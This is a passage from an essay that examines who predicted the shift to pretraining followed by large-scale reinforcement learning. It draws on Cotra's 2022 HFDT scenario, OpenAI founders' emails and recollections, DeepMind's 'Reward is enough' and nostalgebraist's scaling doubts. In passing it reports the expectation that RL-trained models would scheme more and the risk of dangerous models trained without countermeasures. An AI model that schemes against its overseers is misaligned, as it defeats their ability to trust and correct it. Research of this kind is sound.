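People giving feedback could defer to an automatic measure where one existed, much as a manager might judge a salesperson mainly by sales. In a footnote, Cotra expected powerful models to learn from both automatic measures and human feedback, but thought human feedback would be "especially important".

Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a companion page to the post, describes how Alex might keep track of a task as long as a research project, which could take many millions of steps. Alex can store parts of its internal state in a database and retrieve them later. It can also write notes to itself in an ordinary document, and if the notes help it earn more reward, training will reinforce the habit. Cotra thought this particular design was very unlikely to be right, but expected any such model to need some reliable long-term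 memory.

### A baseline made of existing parts

Cotra called the recipe "baseline" HFDT because it only combined techniques that researchers had already used on leading models. GPT-3 had learned by prediction, AlphaStar by imitation before RL, WebGPT and InstructGPT from human feedback, and many game-playing programs from automatic scores. Alex would differ in the size of its network, the quality of its data, and the range and difficulty of its tasks. Cotra wrote that a team could potentially start training a model like Alex "right away" if it had a suitable untrained network, enough computing power, and enough money to pay people to write and grade tasks.

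Cotra left out methods that had not yet produced a leading model. One was giving feedback on a network's internal computation instead of its actions. Another was having AI systems debate each other so that people could supervise work they didn't fully understand.

The story also assumes that training larger models on more and harder tasks, without changing the basic method, will eventually produce models that can advance science and technology on their own. Cotra called this assumption "HFDT scales far". She found it plausible enough to explore, but said she would not defend it in the post.

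Cotra explained why pretraining and RL should work well together. In her view, programs such as AlphaStar arguably memorise large numbers of moves and tactics, whereas a network that has to predict many genres of text very accurately can't rely on memory or crude statistics. Training therefore pushes it to learn general principles, such as how causes lead to effects. RL on varied and difficult tasks would then build on those principles and teach the network to plan. In this account, unlike in her 2021 post, RL adds new ability.

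### What Cotra committed herself to

Cotra wrote that the post's scenario was "not my mainline picture" of how transformative AI would arrive. The post is easy to mistake for a forecast because she tells Alex's story in the present tense with few caveats, and she warned readers about this. She expected slower progress and more specialised models sharing the work. She also expected companies to keep training their large models for years while people used them, so that most of the later training would come from doing real work.

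Cotra put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%, and thought that the sooner it came, the more likely developers were to have built it in roughly this way. She considered baseline HFDT "a salient guess" for how developers would build it if it came in the next few years, provided that nothing unforeseen got in the way and researchers saw no reason to try something much harder. She also said that HFDT might not work at all, for example because the necessary models might be too expensive or because developers might not be able to produce enough hard and varied tasks.

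The 5% was a lower bound, and it concerned when transformative AI would arrive, whatever the method. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave transformative AI a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Linear interpolation between the first two figures gives a little over 20% by mid-2032. Neither text gives a probability that HFDT would succeed.

### Alex and the models that companies built

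| Feature | Alex | Leading models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of training | prediction, imitation, RL | the same, though R1-Zero skipped imitation and R1 alternated it with RL |
| RL tasks | mathematics, games, software, questions, business advice | mathematics, code and web research, with games playing little part |
| Reward | mixed, with human judgement central | mixed, with automatic checks central to reasoning |
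| Time spent on an answer | quick answers earn more | R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during RL |
| Interface | screen images and keystrokes | mainly text, with control of a computer added for agents |
| Use of earlier models | none, one giant training run | several models reportedly built on one pretrained network |

Cotra was largely right about the order of the stages, the mixture of rewards, most of the tasks, and the goal of ordinary computer work, which agents such as GPT-6 Astra were doing by 2026. Leike and colleagues had suggested similar work for agents in 2018, but Cotra described it being done by a model that had first learned from human data. Games were only one of her five examples, so their absence weakens her account less than Kokotajlo's.

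The last two rows of the table count little against Cotra, because she made both choices to keep the story simple. She gave the model a screen and keyboard, but expected real models to have input and output formats better suited to machines. She also described a single training run, but her main expectation, that companies would keep improving the same large models, was closer to what SemiAnalysis later reported about OpenAI.

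Cotra's emphasis on human judgement is a more serious problem. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without human ratings, and Cotra had listed training on "100% automated reward signals" as an alternative to HFDT. Her definition therefore excludes the clearest published example of large-scale RL on a pretrained model. The definition fits the finished R1 better, although preference rewards played only a small part in that model's training.

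Cotra's post focused on the risks of human feedback partly because many researchers already agreed that fully automated rewards were dangerous but were more optimistic about human feedback. In the LessWrong discussion of *Without specific countermeasures*, she wrote that safety researchers had worked on human feedback partly to move companies away from a worse option, which was to train a model on automatic rewards, such as for proving theorems, and wait for it to become smart enough to be helpful in general. Reasoning models later gained much of their ability in a fairly similar way, which she had seen as a possibility but hoped companies would avoid.

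Human judgement may still prove essential for some of the work on her list. Developers can't use a compiler to check whether business advice is good, and companies have published little about how they reward agents for office work.

The largest omission from Cotra's account is long written reasoning. Alex's training never has it write out its reasoning before answering, and the reward for mathematics favours speed. Nye and colleagues had similarly proposed rewarding shorter scratchpads in 2021. Alex's notes to itself come closest to what reasoning models do, but Cotra treated them as an aid to memory.

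In March 2023 Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it was an open question whether people could get a day's work out of models that were superhuman only at short tasks. She mentioned telling the models to think step by step as one possibility. She also expected companies to try harder to get the most out of each model once a new one cost billions of dollars. OpenAI apparently did this with GPT-4o, but it used large-scale RL, whereas Cotra spoke of prompts and better ways to set the models up.

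### Objections from 2022 and how they have fared

A doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge replied that the chance of baseline HFDT producing an autonomous scientist was approximately zero. The student broke research into steps and thought several, including inventing hypotheses, choosing experiments and judging the finished paper, would need major breakthroughs. People find it hard to give good feedback on such work, rewards are rare, and a single project can take a very long time. RL from human feedback had worked on short tasks with frequent, accurate feedback, and its performance dropped as soon as the feedback became sparse.

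Another commenter answered that in 2017, when the transformer was new, someone could have made much the same argument about many things language models had since learned to do. Someone else replied that the problem might not arise in fields such as mathematics, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

Mathematics did turn out to be the exception. In January 2026 Cotra gave about a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog she co-founded, scores that forecast and nine others as of 13 August. By then AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally verified proofs or counterexamples. Cotra thought AI had beaten the forecast in spirit, although several people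 doubted at the time that agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. Many more results have followed.

An estimate of approximately zero now looks far too confident. But the student had found a real weakness in human feedback, which DeepSeek largely avoided by basing rewards on automated checks. The success in mathematics is therefore better evidence for large-scale RL on a pretrained model than for HFDT's use of human feedback.

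It also leaves open whether HFDT can scale as far as Cotra's "HFDT scales far" assumption says. According to a summary of her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 Cotra saw a 10% chance that year of near-full automation of AI research, and a 5% chance of AI that beats the best human experts at any task they can do remotely. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February, she said AI that beats experts in this way would probably arrive in the early 2030s.

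Long tasks have also become easier for models, though unevenly. In her 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra explained why such tasks are difficult using the example of signing up for a web service, which might take 20 small steps. People get each step right about 99.99% of the time, so they succeed in 99.8% of their attempts. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in only 12%.

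Three years later, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the video game *Pokémon Red* in about 112,000 steps. Cotra counted this towards a forecast that did not allow special training on the game. In March 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January software forecasts already seemed "much too conservative". But in August she thought AI was still clearly far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests, because a project of that size would expose its lapses in reliability and judgement.

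Confidence in RL fluctuated over these years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how the great excitement that greeted reasoning models faded during 2025, along with hopes for RL on easily checkable subjects. Results in 2026 reversed much of that disappointment. In August, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching milestones across all ten of her forecasts 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted in January.

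One reader in the LessWrong discussion found it hard to believe that companies would release such a model, since executives were already terrified of lawsuits and bad publicity. ChatGPT appeared four months later, and companies now sell agents that act on their users' computers. Branwen had made the same mistake in May 2022.

Another reader guessed that Alex would care mostly about near-term results, because Magma would prefer quick training. Cotra replied that Magma could give a provisional reward at once and revise it months later, once it knew the outcome. The published recipes fit the reader's guess better, since DeepSeek used rules to score each answer without waiting to see its effects.

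### Credit for a synthesis

Cotra's recipe used existing techniques, and she did not claim to have invented them. This made her warning stronger, because a company that needs no new ideas can start sooner. Others in the industry already expected the recipe to work, so the post is partly a record of their views. Cotra reported that, judging from informal conversations, many machine-learning researchers would bet on something like it, and that several major companies were already trying to scale up models trained in a similar way.

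That belief was far from universal. The Cambridge student had discussed paths to general AI with many academics and some people at DeepMind and Google Brain, and reported that the vast majority thought important pieces were missing. An OpenAI employee replied that they had never knowingly met a researcher who shared the student's view. The employee acknowledged that both had heard from unrepresentative groups, but the exchange suggests that the idea was common at OpenAI and controversial elsewhere, so Cotra was not just repeating a consensus.

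She also argued that this route would probably come before others because it required the fewest new techniques. That reason has held up well, since R1 combined prediction, imitation, automatic checks and preference rewards, all of which researchers had already used on language models when she wrote.

Cotra's post does very well on four of the six tests, which are the order of stages, the breadth of the data, the scale of RL and the source of reward. She listed the kinds of work a model would practise and how people or programs might score each one, whereas Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario relied on games. She did much less well on learned reasoning, and her commitment was weak.

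In the interview that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, podcast host Rob Wiblin looked back on his 2023 conversation with Cotra. He said that she had not come up with all of the ideas in it but had been "ahead of the curve", for example in expecting models to scheme more once developers brought RL "back into the mix". Wiblin was a friendly host and was judging the conversation rather than the 2022 post, but his judgement fits the post too. Cotra deserves substantial credit for working out in detail what the path would involve, but less for predicting that companies would take it, because her best guess at the time was a slower path with more specialised models.

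## Later recollections of private plans

Cotra published her reasoning in 2022, so anyone can compare it with what happened. The people who built the first reasoning models mostly planned in private, so outsiders know their plans from interviews, often recorded years later, and from emails that came out in a lawsuit.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the boldest of these claims. According to the description of his April 2026 interview on The Knowledge Project podcast, *OpenAI Co-Founder*, a retreat in Napa, California, produced the "three-step technical plan OpenAI has followed for a decade". The retreat was around November 2015, at about the time Schmidhuber published *On Learning to Think*. If the plan described today's method, OpenAI's founders could claim to have foreseen it very early.

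### The three points

Brockman had told the story before, in December 2020, when he recalled writing the plan down in November 2015, just before OpenAI's launch. Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020) gives the points as "Solve reinforcement learning. Solve unsupervised learning. Gradually learn more complicated things."

Brockman's recollection is more credible because he gave that interview almost four years before o1. The success of reasoning models can't have influenced his memory, although the success of GPT-3 a few months before the interview might have. But Tech Brew reports what he remembered of the note, and a copy of the note would be much better evidence.

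Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, confirms part of the story in *What could make AI conscious?*, an undated interview on the Gradient Dissent podcast. He remembers meeting Brockman, Sutskever, Sam Altman, John Schulman and Andrej Karpathy in Napa that November and discussing the steps to AGI and what was still missing. His account supports the date and subject of the meeting, but not the three points. He also says that OpenAI began with all sorts of projects and no clear idea of exactly what it wanted to build, which is hard to reconcile with ten years of following a plan.

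The plan lists RL first, whereas companies now train by prediction first. A laboratory can study two techniques in one order and use them in the other, so the list isn't exactly a mistake, but it also can't count as a forecast of how to train a network. In 2020 Brockman told Tech Brew that OpenAI had made progress on the first two points and was working on the third, with GPT-3 as his example. GPT-3 had learned by prediction alone, so he was describing progress in two lines of research, not two stages in the training of one model.

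The points are also very general. In his Paris lecture a few months after Napa, LeCun discussed the same branches of machine learning and listed how to combine them as an unsolved problem. An ambitious laboratory founded in 2015 would have wanted to solve both, whatever it believed about how they fitted together.

### The goals OpenAI published in 2016

Seven months after the retreat, the founders described their plans in public. OpenAI (2016) posted a list of technical goals on 20 June, signed by Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Elon Musk:

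1. Build a measure of how well one agent achieves its user's goals in many environments, including games, robotics and language tasks.
2. Get an ordinary, commercially available robot to do basic housework.
3. Build an agent that can carry out a complex task described in words, and ask questions if the description is ambiguous.
4. Train a single agent to solve a wide variety of games.

The third goal is a fair description of what AI agents do in 2026. The founders noted that existing methods could translate or parse sentences but could not hold a conversation, fully understand a document or follow complicated instructions. They expected these skills to require "new learning algorithms and paradigms", and did not suggest that a network might learn the skills by predicting large amounts of text.

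The two main points of the Napa plan appear together under the fourth goal. The founders wrote that learning to play games quickly and well would require "significant advances in generative models and reinforcement learning". Generative models learn to produce data like their training examples, and language models are one kind. This supports Brockman's memory, since it shows that by mid-2016 OpenAI expected one agent to need both techniques. It does not show which would come first, or that the generative model would learn from human writing. The founders said only that their projects had "shared cores", so progress on one would probably help the others.

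They also admitted that "our current ideas will not be enough" to reach their long-term goal, so they probably did not yet know how to get there.

### Self-play in the founders' emails

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the company, and many of the founders' emails became public as a result of the dispute. OpenAI (2024) published some of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others from the court case.

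The first useful exchange dates from February 2016, three months after Napa. Musk suggested that linking many neural networks together might be the right approach. Sutskever replied that several problems remained, including unsupervised learning, transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to help with another) and lifetime learning, and that results on language were still poor. He thought the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that large computing clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people.

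By June 2017 Sutskever gave computing power far more weight. He wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and asked for ten times as many graphics chips within two months. Under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI", he said he wanted to train agents against one another because their opponents would always be equally capable, so the challenge would never run out. He added that simple rules can require very complex strategies, so the method gets "something out of nothing".

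Pretraining is nearly the opposite, because a network gets most of its knowledge from what people have already written. In the one language project that Sutskever listed under self-play, agents invented their own language. Such a language might help the agents cooperate, but it would contain nothing people know about medicine or law.

A month later Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a theorem that mathematicians had long failed to prove and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. By July 2020 GPT-3 was arguably a convincing chatbot, but the other forecasts had not come true. GPT-f, which OpenAI introduced that September, mostly found proofs of theorems that people had already proved.

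Sutskever thought computers might be fast enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that researchers would then find the right algorithm within "2–4 further years", which gives a range of 2023 to 2025. RL on language models took off in those years, from OpenAI's first encouraging results in mid-2023 to o1 and R1. He passes the test of commitment better than almost anyone else before 2022, because he was firm, gave dates, and asked for millions of dollars based on them. But he expected the discovery to come from experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation" rather than from RL on language models.

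Brockman agreed with him. In an email of 31 January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI had "a credible path (self-play in a competitive multiagent environment)", which he thought AlphaGo and OpenAI's Dota program had validated. AlphaGo was an imperfect example of self-play, since the version that beat Lee Sedol had first learned from human games. Brockman listed machine translation among the field's breakthroughs but did not include language in the path.

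These emails are the best evidence of what the founders believed in 2017, because nobody could revise them with hindsight. But both sides released them to argue about money and control of the company, not research. Sutskever and Brockman were also writing to their main donor, who liked visible victories, so they had reason to emphasize games and robots. Other documents from the same months may contain more about language.

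Sutskever also discussed these ideas publicly at about the same time, in an MIT talk called *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*. He said RL was exciting because it might produce an algorithm that learns as fast as possible. Pretraining later gave language models a good deal of meta-learning ability, but the talk's title pairs meta-learning with self-play. His work on GPT-f in 2020 is stronger evidence that he combined prediction with RL.

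### Both halves in one interview

Brockman was interested in text prediction by 2017, when he discussed it in Y Combinator's podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*. OpenAI had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and it had also learned to distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones as well as the best existing systems. Brockman explained that such a network first learns spelling and punctuation, then begins to learn meaning if it has spare capacity. A slightly smaller network did not show the effect. Nobody knew what a larger one would do because computers couldn't run it yet, but he expected that they would be able to within a few years, and that this would bring "qualitatively different behaviors".

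This was a good forecast of the first stage, made more than two years before GPT-3. Brockman predicted a result, gave a reason for it, and said roughly when people could test it.

In the same interview, Brockman described a small case of imitation followed by RL. In Dota, players can stand in front of their own side's computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down, a skill called creep blocking. Brockman spent about a month training a network to copy this from recordings of expert players. The network learned the movements but not their purpose, so it sometimes zigzagged when there were no soldiers to block. A colleague then improved it with RL, and Brockman told Y Combinator that it became the best at creep blocking that anyone had seen.

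Brockman told these two stories separately, the first as evidence for faster hardware and the second as his "one machine learning contribution" to the Dota project. Combined, they would have given the outline of the two-stage path, which is to train a very large network to predict human text and then use reward to teach it what the text is for.

The separation lasted at least another year. The abstract of Brockman's (2018) conference talk, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, lists OpenAI's results in robotics, Dota and language side by side. It attributes all of them to simple ideas and a lot of computing power, which was doubling every three and a half months in the largest training runs.

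Brockman's later comments on scale also suggest that OpenAI learned as it went along. On Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by the Stripe co-founder John Collison, he said that some people think OpenAI set out to prove the scaling hypothesis, but "it was almost the other way around". The Dota team started with 16 processor cores and kept doubling the number, and each time the program got about twice as good. This fits the change in Sutskever's emails between 2016 and 2017. It also makes Brockman's own account of a plan followed for ten years less convincing.

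### Universe, and a diagnosis made in hindsight

OpenAI tried to build general computer-using agents in its early years. Its Universe project gave agents a large collection of environments to practise in, and Andrej Karpathy worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), that this was "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random rarely completes a task and earns a reward, so it uses a lot of computing power without learning. "You have to get the language model first", he said, because pretraining gives a network useful internal representations of what it sees.

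The odds work as they do for a 20-token answer. If a task takes six clicks in the right order and each page offers 50 places to click, an agent clicking at random succeeds about once in 16 billion attempts ($50^6$). An agent that understands each page well enough to pick the right click half the time succeeds once in 64.

John Schulman remembers Universe in much the same way. According to TeamDay's interview summary, *John Schulman*, he thinks the idea was right but perhaps a decade too early. OpenAI wanted to train one agent on many environments at once, but the system was unwieldy and what the models learned did not carry over to new situations. His emphasis on generalisation differs slightly from Karpathy's on scarce rewards, since an agent can collect plenty of rewards and still fail to generalise, but pretraining helps with both problems.

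Their diagnosis is convincing, but they gave it after companies had built agents on top of language models. Ranzato and colleagues and LeCun had already warned in writing that learning from reward alone takes far too long, which is half of the diagnosis. The other half is the remedy of pretraining on text and then applying RL, and Luketina and colleagues came closest to it in their 2019 survey.

An email from January 2018, made public by the lawsuit, shows some of Karpathy's thinking soon after Universe. He was working for Musk at Tesla by then and wrote to him about OpenAI's prospects. He suspected that computing power was necessary "and possibly even sufficient" for AGI, and noted that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He did not mention language models. The email was mainly about how to pay for research, so the omission proves little, but his 2025 explanation still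 has no written version from the time.

Karpathy also told Patel that he had always been suspicious of games as a route to AGI and wanted something more like an accountant, working in the real digital world. His choice of project supports this. He had the right goal, and he learned from the project's failure what had to come first.

### Why OpenAI gave up on robots

Of these insiders, Zaremba stated the right order most clearly, in an interview with Gradient Dissent. He had run OpenAI's robotics team, which taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, and said he had recently disbanded it. When the team started, he said, its members thought they could go very far with RL and data the robots generated themselves. He now believed that pretraining provided "100X cheaper IQ points" and that it "might be followed with other techniques". Robotics had no equivalent of the web's text to pretrain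 on, so OpenAI moved its effort to fields that had more data.

The factor of 100 is a figure of speech, since networks aren't measured in IQ points. Zaremba had spent years on RL without pretraining, and he called closing the team a hard decision. He stopped because he thought pretraining should come first, and that decision is stronger evidence of what he believed than a remark in an interview.

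Zaremba discussed GPT-3 and described Karpathy as still working at Tesla, so he was speaking between mid-2020 and mid-2022, probably in 2021. By then the GPT-3 paper had already suggested adding RL to prediction. Zaremba did not say which techniques would follow pretraining, but RL is the natural guess because he had just said that it worked extremely well.

He traces both the discovery of scaling and the use of human feedback to safety research. He says one group at OpenAI was studying what it would take to build AGI when it discovered how much models improved with scale. Another group wanted to give models human values, and its work on human feedback also made them more capable. Brockman, too, presented human feedback as safety research. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI's systems could learn human preferences but were still at an "early proof of concept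 stage". If these accounts are right, some of what looks like preparation for the two-stage path began as safety work.

### Amodei's document on computing power

Dario Amodei has described an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute", which he wrote at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. By his account, he argued that progress depends mostly on computing power, data and a training objective that keeps working as both increase, and much less on clever techniques.

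Such an argument would have prepared readers to put large amounts of computing power into prediction, and later into RL. It would not have implied that one should come before the other, because a laboratory that accepted the argument could just as well have scaled up self-play. Sutskever and Karpathy expressed similar views in emails from 2017 and 2018, which have dates and fixed wording. Amodei's account of his document remains a recollection until outsiders can check its full text and date.

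### Ranking the claims by their evidence

These recollections help explain why OpenAI was ready to combine pretraining with large-scale RL once that became practical. It had spent years learning to run RL on thousands of processor cores while other employees trained ever larger language models. A company that had worked only on language would have had to gain that RL experience first. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who led the machine learning for Dota, were among those working on RL, and Pachocki was chief scientist by the time OpenAI wrote about the origins of its reasoning models.

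Being ready is different from having predicted the path, since OpenAI was also ready for self-play and had put a lot of work into robots. The order of this table reflects how firmly a dated record supports each claim, not how close the claim came to the truth:

| Claim | Evidence | Relation to the two-stage path |
|---|---|---|
| One agent will need better generative models and better RL | public document, June 2016 | both ingredients, no order |
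| Larger text predictors will behave in new ways | recorded interview, 2017 | first stage only |
| Self-play is a credible path to AGI | private emails of 2017 and 2018, released later | a rival path |
| Pretrain first, then use other techniques | undated recording, probably 2021 | right order, second stage not named |
| The three-step Napa plan | memory, reported five years later | both ingredients, with RL listed first |
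| Computing power matters more than clever methods | memory of an internal document | compatible with several paths |
| Universe needed a language model first | memory, reported in 2025 | right order, in hindsight |

Brockman kept a private diary, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* quotes a court filing that cites his entry for 6 November 2017, apparently about the company's structure. If his note from November 2015 also survives, it would show what he wrote at the time and could strengthen the case for the Napa plan. If it contains only the three points he remembers, it would prove that OpenAI set out to master both prediction and RL, but it wouldn't show when anyone there decided to apply RL to a model trained on prediction.

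## What other researchers expected in the same years

A forecast of pretraining followed by RL deserves more credit if few people shared it, but nobody knows how many did. No known expert survey or forecasting question from 2016 to early 2022 covered how developers would train the most capable systems. In the large surveys of the period, experts estimated when machines would match people at various tasks, not which methods would achieve this. Personal impressions conflict, as the Cambridge student's and the OpenAI employee's did when they discussed Cotra's post. Capable researchers did argue for other approaches in published work, and most of those approaches left out either pretraining or large-scale RL.

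### Reinforcement learning without human data

Others besides OpenAI's founders bet on agents that learn from their own experience. The best-known case for this approach came from DeepMind in May 2021. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that all the abilities people call intelligence serve a single purpose, maximising reward in some environment.

Silver and colleagues argued that even a simple goal can require many abilities. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. An agent rewarded for every round pebble it collects might do best by learning about tides, building tools and eventually founding a company to collect pebbles. They argued that in a rich enough world, a single reward would produce perception, memory, language and social skill. They conjectured that powerful agents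 learning by trial and error in such a world would become generally intelligent in practice, but gave no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

"Reward is enough" (2021) acknowledged that predicting text had been very successful, citing GPT-3, but doubted that this was sufficient, because prediction does not tell an agent what to do. A salesperson, for example, chooses words for their effect on a customer. The paper also argued that no existing collection of text contains the words people will need to control a new disease. Learning from recordings is limited in a similar way, because even a large set of data on squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

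These objections have held up well and make a good case for a second stage of training, but the first stage is missing. Silver and colleagues did leave room for it, writing that an agent may need some knowledge before it has any experience, as a newborn gazelle does when it meets a lion. But they thought "the difficulty of constructing useful prior knowledge" limited how much an agent could have. GPT-3 had already shown that engineers could build a great deal of it from text. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), addressed a different question, whether a single number can serve as the reward.

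Two months after "Reward is enough", DeepMind published an experiment in the same spirit, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world that software can rearrange in endless ways. Each game gives a player a goal built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and a reward of 1 for every time step in which the goal is met. After 700,000 games, the agent could earn some reward in every test game that a person could solve. The test games included versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which the agent had never played.

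Two of the XLand findings are relevant to pretraining followed by RL. First, RL on a fixed set of tasks did not work, so the researchers had to keep generating new tasks to suit the agent's current ability. OpenAI's Lean team had the same problem a few months later and addressed it by collecting statements of varied difficulty. Second, about 30 minutes of further training on a new game could improve the agent dramatically, whereas agents trained on that game from scratch often failed completely. Broad training followed by RL on a particular task therefore helped even without any text. But XLand could teach an agent only about things like spheres, floors and opponents, and not about subjects like law or medicine, however long it played.

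In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, who had earlier written "Reward is enough" with two colleagues, acknowledged that agents trained in simulations had never moved on to open-ended problems without clear rewards. Language models had overtaken those agents because human text covers so many tasks. But Silver and Sutton thought that the field had also lost the ability of programs such as AlphaZero to discover things for themselves. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, they argued, might explain physics in terms of spirits, and only contact with the world could correct it. They wanted agents that learn continuously for months or years from measured results. A health assistant, for example, would receive reward when its user's sleep and resting heart rate improved, not when an expert liked its advice.

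In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton were right that human ratings would not take models far enough, and that models would gain a lot from practice with rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion. But both of their main examples began with human data. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people before it generated 100 million of its own. DeepSeek's R1 started from a network pretrained on human text. Both examples are better evidence for combining pretraining with reinforcement learning than for skipping pretraining.

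Silver and Sutton have since started companies to pursue the stronger version of their view. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Its new cofounders include Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on XLand. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investor Sequoia, Huang and Lin promise a system that discovers all its knowledge through experience, with "No pre-training". Sutton left another company in July to found Oak Lab, which aims to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence. Learning without human data still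 has serious backers, although a high valuation is not evidence that it works.

### Prediction alone

Many enthusiasts for GPT-3 expected to need very little RL. The blogger nostalgebraist, or nost for short, disagreed with them but set out their reasoning more clearly than most of them did. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), the argument has four steps:

1. More computing power and data will keep reducing a language model's prediction error, without any new ideas.
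2. The error may keep falling until only the true randomness of text remains.
3. A model that good would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict an advanced mathematics textbook or a debate between leading economists perfectly, it would have to be able to write one.
4. The abilities will arrive soon enough to matter, because each affordable increase in scale makes a model noticeably smarter.

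nost accepted everything except the last step. The most valuable abilities might depend on the final sliver of error, which could take 100 more factors of ten in computing power to remove. The enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2. Branwen's extrapolation to 2027 was an attempt to put a date on the same argument.

If they had been right, RL would have remained a small part of training, like the cherry in LeCun's picture. The clearest test came in 2025 with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had trained with nearly ten times as much computing power as GPT-4. Many users found it underwhelming, and *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, an undated forum post, urges people who had expected pretraining to produce powerful AI soon to reconsider. By the formula Branwen used, ten times the compute reduces prediction error by only about 10%, so a modest improvement roughly fits the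 trend. The weak point is the assumption that such improvements would be enough. Meanwhile, RL had greatly improved R1-Zero's mathematics with no further pretraining.

Some commenters on the post defended pretraining. One pointed out that GPT-4.5 was very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and disappointing only compared with newer models. The same commenter expected that by 2028 to 2030 companies might have 120 to 250 times as much training compute as GPT-4.5 had used. Another wrote that pretraining only has to go far enough for a pretrained model with RL on top to automate AI research. That is a good argument for pretraining as the first of two stages, but not for relying on prediction alone.

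Nobody has taken prediction alone to its limit, because developers found that RL brought quicker gains. Supporters of prediction alone may still have been right about what it would eventually achieve with enough data and computing power. They were right about pretraining when many experts dismissed it, and every reasoning model depends on it.

### Asking for good results instead of reinforcing them

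Decision Transformer, a method from June 2021, kept rewards but replaced RL with prediction. Its inventors included Pieter Abbeel, who had shown the picture of a cake covered in cherries. The method uses recordings of past behaviour, good and bad, such as old games. Engineers first label every step of a recording with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

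They then write each recording as one long sequence of labels, situations and actions:

$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$$

A transformer learns to predict each action from what comes before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Once it is trained, a person enters a high target return, such as the score of an excellent game, and the network produces the kind of action that tended to precede such a return. After each step, the software lowers the target by any reward received.

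The method was attractive because training by prediction is stable and was already known to work at a very large scale. On Atari games and simulated robots, it did about as well as the leading RL algorithms that learn from recorded data. If it had worked equally well for everything, developers could have put rewards into the pretraining data and would not have needed a separate RL stage. Jang, in essays from 2021, and Branwen, in a 2022 forecast, took this possibility seriously.

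One weakness is that the network can't distinguish skill from luck. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 10 once in 20 attempts and otherwise nothing. The second action averages only 0.5, but every recording with a return of 10 contains it, so the network chooses it when a user asks for 10.

A more important limit, which Silver and colleagues illustrated with squirrels, is that recordings contain only what someone has already done. In the example of a model learning multiplication by expert iteration, two-thirds of the first correct answers came from the sound method. A Decision Transformer trained on that first batch of attempts and asked for success would use the sound method two-thirds of the time and improve no further. Expert iteration and RL keep improving the model because the improved model makes new attempts and is then trained on them.

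Developers have kept part of the idea. DeepSeek trained R1 partly to imitate correct solutions, which is prediction on examples selected by reward. But it had first used RL to train the model that wrote those solutions.

### The expectation that reasoning would stay weak

nost expected larger language models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language but remain poor at abstract reasoning compared with everything else they did. LeCun's low opinion of language models was similar, and has changed little since.

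In 2021, nost thought that scale made existing abilities more reliable but added no new ones, and the evidence for this was better than it now looks. On most tests in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, though BERT-Large had received extra training on each task and GPT-3 had only examples in its prompt. nost also ran a blog-writing bot and had read tens of thousands of samples from models of many sizes. Text from the larger models made sense for longer but eventually failed just as badly. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore died and was later alive in hospital. When the essay appeared that November, nost added a note that early results from a large set of tests did show some sudden gains in the biggest models.

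An enthusiast called janus explained in the comments how steady progress could produce such jumps. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 10% of tokens, it completes a 100-token task about once in 38,000 attempts. With a 1% error rate it succeeds 37% of the time, and with a 0.1% error rate about 90%.

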